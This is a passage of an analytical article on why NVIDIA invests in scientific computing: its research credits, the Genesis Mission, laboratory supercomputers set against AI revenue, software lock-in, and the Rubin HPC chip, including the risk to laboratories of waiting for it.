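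Credits can cost the donor less than their stated value. NVIDIA's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so products that it normally sold for $1 billion would cost roughly $250 million to make and deliver. Giving them away would cost more than that if NVIDIA could have sold the same chips to someone else. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, described the company's growth forecast as "supply-constrained", which suggests that it could have sold them.

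NVIDIA may also get some of the benefit itself. A cloud provider that serves the government needs processors, and a university team that starts on free NVIDIA hardware may ask for more of it in its next grant application. How likely that is depends on the terms of the commitment, since credits for NVIDIA hardware would help its sales more than a grant that researchers could spend on any company's hardware.

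Researchers could still gain a good deal. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, $200 million a year would pay for 50 million GPU-hours, or about 5,700 GPUs running all year. Even a tiny share could make a simulation campaign possible for a small university group with no supercomputer allocation.

#### Why companies want to join research teams

The Genesis Mission gives companies another reason to take part. Wilkinson reports that large teams had to include a private-sector partner to apply to one $293 million funding programme. Companies were the largest group in the first 278 team awards, ahead of universities and national laboratories.

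A company that joins a project early can influence which machines and libraries the project uses. If a team spends its first year writing CUDA code, it has a strong reason to buy NVIDIA hardware the following year. AMD can do the same with its own credits, so NVIDIA would risk losing some of these teams if it stayed out.

The Genesis Mission drew more than 5,000 proposals in its first year, the largest response in the Energy Department's history, according to Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science. He gave the figure in an NVIDIA blog post of 2 December, which EconoTimes summarises in *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*. Gil runs the programme and NVIDIA is a partner, so his account isn't independent. The number of proposals also shows only that scientists want funding for AI research, not how many simulations they plan to run.

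NVIDIA has worked with the national laboratories for more than two decades, on much more than agents. Constantin lists the Energy Department's largest research supercomputer, at Argonne, and seven new systems at Argonne and Los Alamos.

#### The December announcements in Washington

On 1 December, at its GTC conference in Washington, NVIDIA announced another set of research projects. They include software that simulates the extreme conditions in fusion experiments, and a method that runs on its Groq 3 LPX hardware to correct errors in quantum computers. Verily Health is using NVIDIA's software in a platform for building medical research agents, and a US health research agency is working with NVIDIA on autonomous medical robots.

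NVIDIA presented these projects alongside power-grid management, factory robots and 5G. Ian Buck had told the SC26 audience that faster simulation means faster discovery. He told the Washington audience that computing infrastructure is "an engine of American productivity". NVIDIA is using scientific research to support a wider argument to government that its hardware is infrastructure the country needs, and agents are one of many uses for that hardware.

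### How small supercomputing is beside AI

The day after it announced Rubin HPC, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The table combines NVIDIA's quarterly revenue figures with the latest breakdown in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

| Market, in billions of dollars | Quarter to October 2024 | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 |
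|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 15.6 | 35.1 | 60.1 |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | 15.1 | 16.1 | 47.5 |
| Edge computing | 4.3 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Total | 35.1 | 57.0 | 115.8 |

NVIDIA does not report supercomputing revenue separately. On its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), executives defined hyperscale as public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. National laboratories presumably fall into the other category, which covers AI clouds, industrial and enterprise customers. Revenue in that category nearly tripled in a year, but it also includes companies that rent out AI chips by the thousand, so its growth is a poor measure of sales for science.

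By a rough estimate, laboratories contribute little to NVIDIA's total sales. El Capitan, Livermore's flagship supercomputer, cost about $600 million. If each of the five Vera Rubin machines cost as much and NVIDIA received all the money, the total would be $3 billion, or about two and a half days of NVIDIA's data-centre sales. The actual amount would be lower because HPE and Dell will keep some of the money.

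Supercomputers for AI can be much larger. NVIDIA has said that Solstice, the Argonne machine, will have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. At an assumed $40,000 each, they would cost $4 billion, which is still less than four days of NVIDIA's sales.

NVIDIA expects to be even larger by the time Rubin HPC ships. It forecasts revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, which would bring revenue for this fiscal year to $424 billion. In August, Kress forecast growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Annual revenue would then be roughly $720 billion. To add 1% to that figure, NVIDIA would have to sell enough chips for 12 machines the size of El Capitan every year.

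NVIDIA also gives science little prominence when it describes its business. In its latest annual report, it calls itself a "data center scale AI infrastructure company". When Kress listed the sources of demand in August, she included hyperscalers, AI laboratories, businesses and governments, but did not mention science separately.

Direct sales to laboratories therefore can't explain why NVIDIA puts so much effort into science. Engineering firms, drug companies and banks also run simulations, so they could make the market for Rubin HPC larger. The rest of the explanation is probably that its work in science helps NVIDIA's other sales.

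### How free software sells hardware

NVIDIA can afford to give its models and libraries away because users spend far more on the calculations that follow. An agent that makes $12 worth of calls to Nemotron might launch simulations that take 30,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $120,000 at the same assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour. If a free model leads one more laboratory to run simulations on that scale, that is worth far more to NVIDIA than anything it could charge for the model.

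CUDA-X libraries also make it harder for customers to leave NVIDIA. A group that builds its analysis on cuPhoton or ALCHEMI has to replace those routines before it can move to AMD. The more its workflow depends on them, the cheaper or faster a rival chip has to be to justify the work. Nemotron, by contrast, can run on other companies' chips because anyone can download and adapt it.

NVIDIA is extending this approach beyond its own software. According to secwatch.observer, it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish and download open models. The purchase would give NVIDIA a large role in how scientists find models, including those that compete with Nemotron.

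Agents could strengthen or weaken the effect. An agent tends to use the tools it has good instructions for, and NVIDIA writes such instructions, called skills, for its own libraries. If a scientist asks for a list of stable molecules and doesn't care how the agent gets it, the agent may use NVIDIA's routine by default. But agents are also good at rewriting code. If a coding agent can convert a CUDA program to run on AMD hardware in a week, a laboratory has much less reason to stay with NVIDIA. Livermore's MADA agents already run on an AMD machine.

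NVIDIA's best defence against that kind of switching is faster hardware, which gives it a reason to build Rubin HPC even if the chip adds little to revenue. As software becomes easier to move, laboratories can choose chips more freely on speed and price, and NVIDIA's current chips don't have a clear lead in simulation.

### Public laboratories as reference customers

A reference customer is a buyer whose experience a company can show to other buyers. National laboratories suit this role well because they publish their methods, employ well-known specialists and work on problems that impress outsiders. A drug company is less likely to reveal how it found a molecule.

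The day after the Hamburg announcement, NVIDIA made a similar argument to biotechnology companies in San Diego. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia bets on agentic AI to turbocharge biotech discovery*, reports that Kimberly Powell told them every life-sciences company was "about to become an agent builder". Kerravala puts the annual pharmaceutical research budget at $300 billion. A 1% share would earn NVIDIA $3 billion a year, as much as the five laboratory machines might bring in as one-time sales.

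Los Alamos supplies much of the evidence for such a pitch. NVIDIA used the laboratory's URSA agent to show the speed of its Vera CPU, and it presents the search for actinium binders as an example of an AI co-scientist. Drug companies also need molecules that bind strongly to a target, though they would want laboratory results as well as calculations.

In return, the laboratories get help from engineers who know the hardware, which can be worth more to a small team than a discount. But most of the published results come from projects in which NVIDIA took part, so they show what the company's engineers can achieve with a cooperative partner, and an ordinary customer may do less well.

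National supercomputers can also help NVIDIA sell hardware to governments for AI centres, which could be much larger than the supercomputers themselves. Kress counts "sovereign customers", meaning governments and state-backed buyers, among the main sources of demand for AI hardware. A ministry considering a national AI centre can look at Blue Lion or HLRE-5, both in Germany, and see that public institutions already rely on NVIDIA.

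### Other explanations for Rubin HPC

ServerNews sees the chip as NVIDIA's formal return to traditional HPC after several years of putting AI first. The B300's sharp cut in native FP64 is good evidence that NVIDIA's priorities had shifted toward AI. A separate chip for simulation would be a real change, because not every design choice would have to suit AI too.

The word "return" is partly an overstatement. NVIDIA kept selling to laboratories throughout, but the kind of chip they could buy changed. It is too early to tell how far Rubin HPC departs from the AI chips. If it has four of the current Rubin dies, it will be a larger version of the same design. A new die with fewer tensor cores would be stronger evidence that NVIDIA had changed its priorities.

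Competition from AMD is another likely reason. ServerNews argues that investors will want to know whether Rubin HPC can narrow AMD's lead in high-precision calculation. AMD plans to ship its MI430X in early 2027 and has already won the contract for Oak Ridge National Laboratory's next flagship, Discovery. Laboratories often choose a supplier years before they receive a machine, so a company that waits until its chip is ready to announce it can miss a round of purchases. NVIDIA's early announcement gives a laboratory with a 2028 budget a reason to delay its choice.

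NVIDIA has not published an FP64 rate, which makes this explanation harder to judge. If it mainly wanted to answer AMD, publishing a rate above AMD's 288 teraflops would have helped most. NVIDIA may not have settled the design, or its rate may be lower than AMD's. Its emphasis on core counts and data movement would make sense in either case, because AMD's FP64 advantage matters least for memory-bound codes.

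The most sceptical explanation is that NVIDIA is marketing ordinary simulation hardware as hardware for agents. Much of the June and November material supports this. Three of the five laboratory machines have no stated connection with agents. The subtitle of NVIDIA's press release on the Vera CPU rack includes "Higher Performance for Agentic Science", but the customer named in the release is a climate centre, and Buck's comments there are about large datasets and memory.

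Agents can still benefit from the hardware. The label misleads mainly when buyers conclude that a laboratory doesn't need the hardware if it has no agents, or must have it if it does. Most centres can better judge whether they need it by listing the programs that use the most machine time.

These explanations are compatible. NVIDIA could have started designing the chip to win back simulation customers from AMD, then used agents to explain why demand for simulation will grow. That would also explain why its argument includes so few numbers on agents: if the chip already made sense for existing simulation codes, NVIDIA wouldn't have needed a careful forecast of agent demand to approve it.

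### The risk of waiting for a 2028 chip

NVIDIA could still drop Rubin HPC, as HardverFokusz.hu reports it did with Rubin CPX. ServerNews draws the same comparison. NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX in September 2025 as a GPU for AI models that read very long inputs, such as large codebases, and planned to release it at the end of 2026.

The precedent is worrying because Rubin CPX served AI, NVIDIA's largest market, and simulation is a much smaller one. If advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory are still in short supply in 2028, Rubin HPC will compete for parts with AI processors that sell in far greater numbers. NVIDIA would then have a financial reason to delay Rubin HPC or make only a few. If demand for AI slowed, the simulation chip would become more attractive to produce, because NVIDIA would need other uses for the capacity covered by its supply commitments, which have risen from $279 billion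 to $390 billion. Laboratories could absorb only a small part of that capacity.

NVIDIA also has reasons not to cancel Rubin HPC. National laboratories are long-standing customers with influence in government, and cancelling a chip they had planned around would damage relationships NVIDIA is spending money to build. The chip may also share most of its parts with other Rubin products, which would make it cheaper to finish.

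Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder, announced the $1 billion commitment in October and resigned as chief executive on 12 November, four days before the Rubin HPC launch. His resignation followed press reports about his private life. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Kress became interim chief executive while the board considers internal and external candidates. Kress has since said "our roadmap is on track". A permanent successor will inherit the chip and the five-year commitment, and could review either.

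Supercomputing centres know that a cancelled chip can delay a machine by years. Argonne planned its Aurora supercomputer for 2018 around an Intel processor called Knights Hill. Intel dropped the processor in 2017, Argonne and Intel redesigned the machine, and engineers did not finish installing it until 2023.

#### When waiting pays off

The decision to wait depends on how much faster the new chip is and whether it arrives on time. Suppose a laboratory can install a machine at the start of 2027 or wait until the middle of 2028 for a Rubin HPC machine at the same price. It wants to complete as much work as possible by the end of 2031. The first machine runs for five years and the second for three and a half, so the second has to be faster by a factor of at least:

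5 / 3.5 = 1.43

If Rubin HPC arrives a year late, it has only two and a half years to catch up, and the required factor rises to 2.

For a memory-bound code, whether the laboratory should wait for Rubin HPC depends on the chip's bandwidth. If it is only three times Blackwell's, waiting would be a mistake. If bandwidth rises as much as the core count, the chip will be 1.74 times as fast as the current Rubin GPU. The laboratory would then complete about 22% more work by waiting, but about 13% less if the chip came a year late.

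This calculation leaves out the value of early results. An agent campaign that finds a good material in 2027 can guide experiments in 2028, while a laboratory that waits has only its old machine in the meantime. The calculation also omits electricity, which could favour the newer chip.

A laboratory can reduce the risk by buying part of its system now and negotiating an option on Rubin HPC, with a right to choose another processor if the chip is late or slower than promised. It can also keep its main codes running on both NVIDIA and AMD hardware. That takes extra work, but a cancelled product would then delay the laboratory by months instead of years. NVIDIA's June press release includes the standard warning that features, pricing, availability and specifications are "subject to change without notice", so a buyer who needs firm figures for 2028 will need them in a contract.
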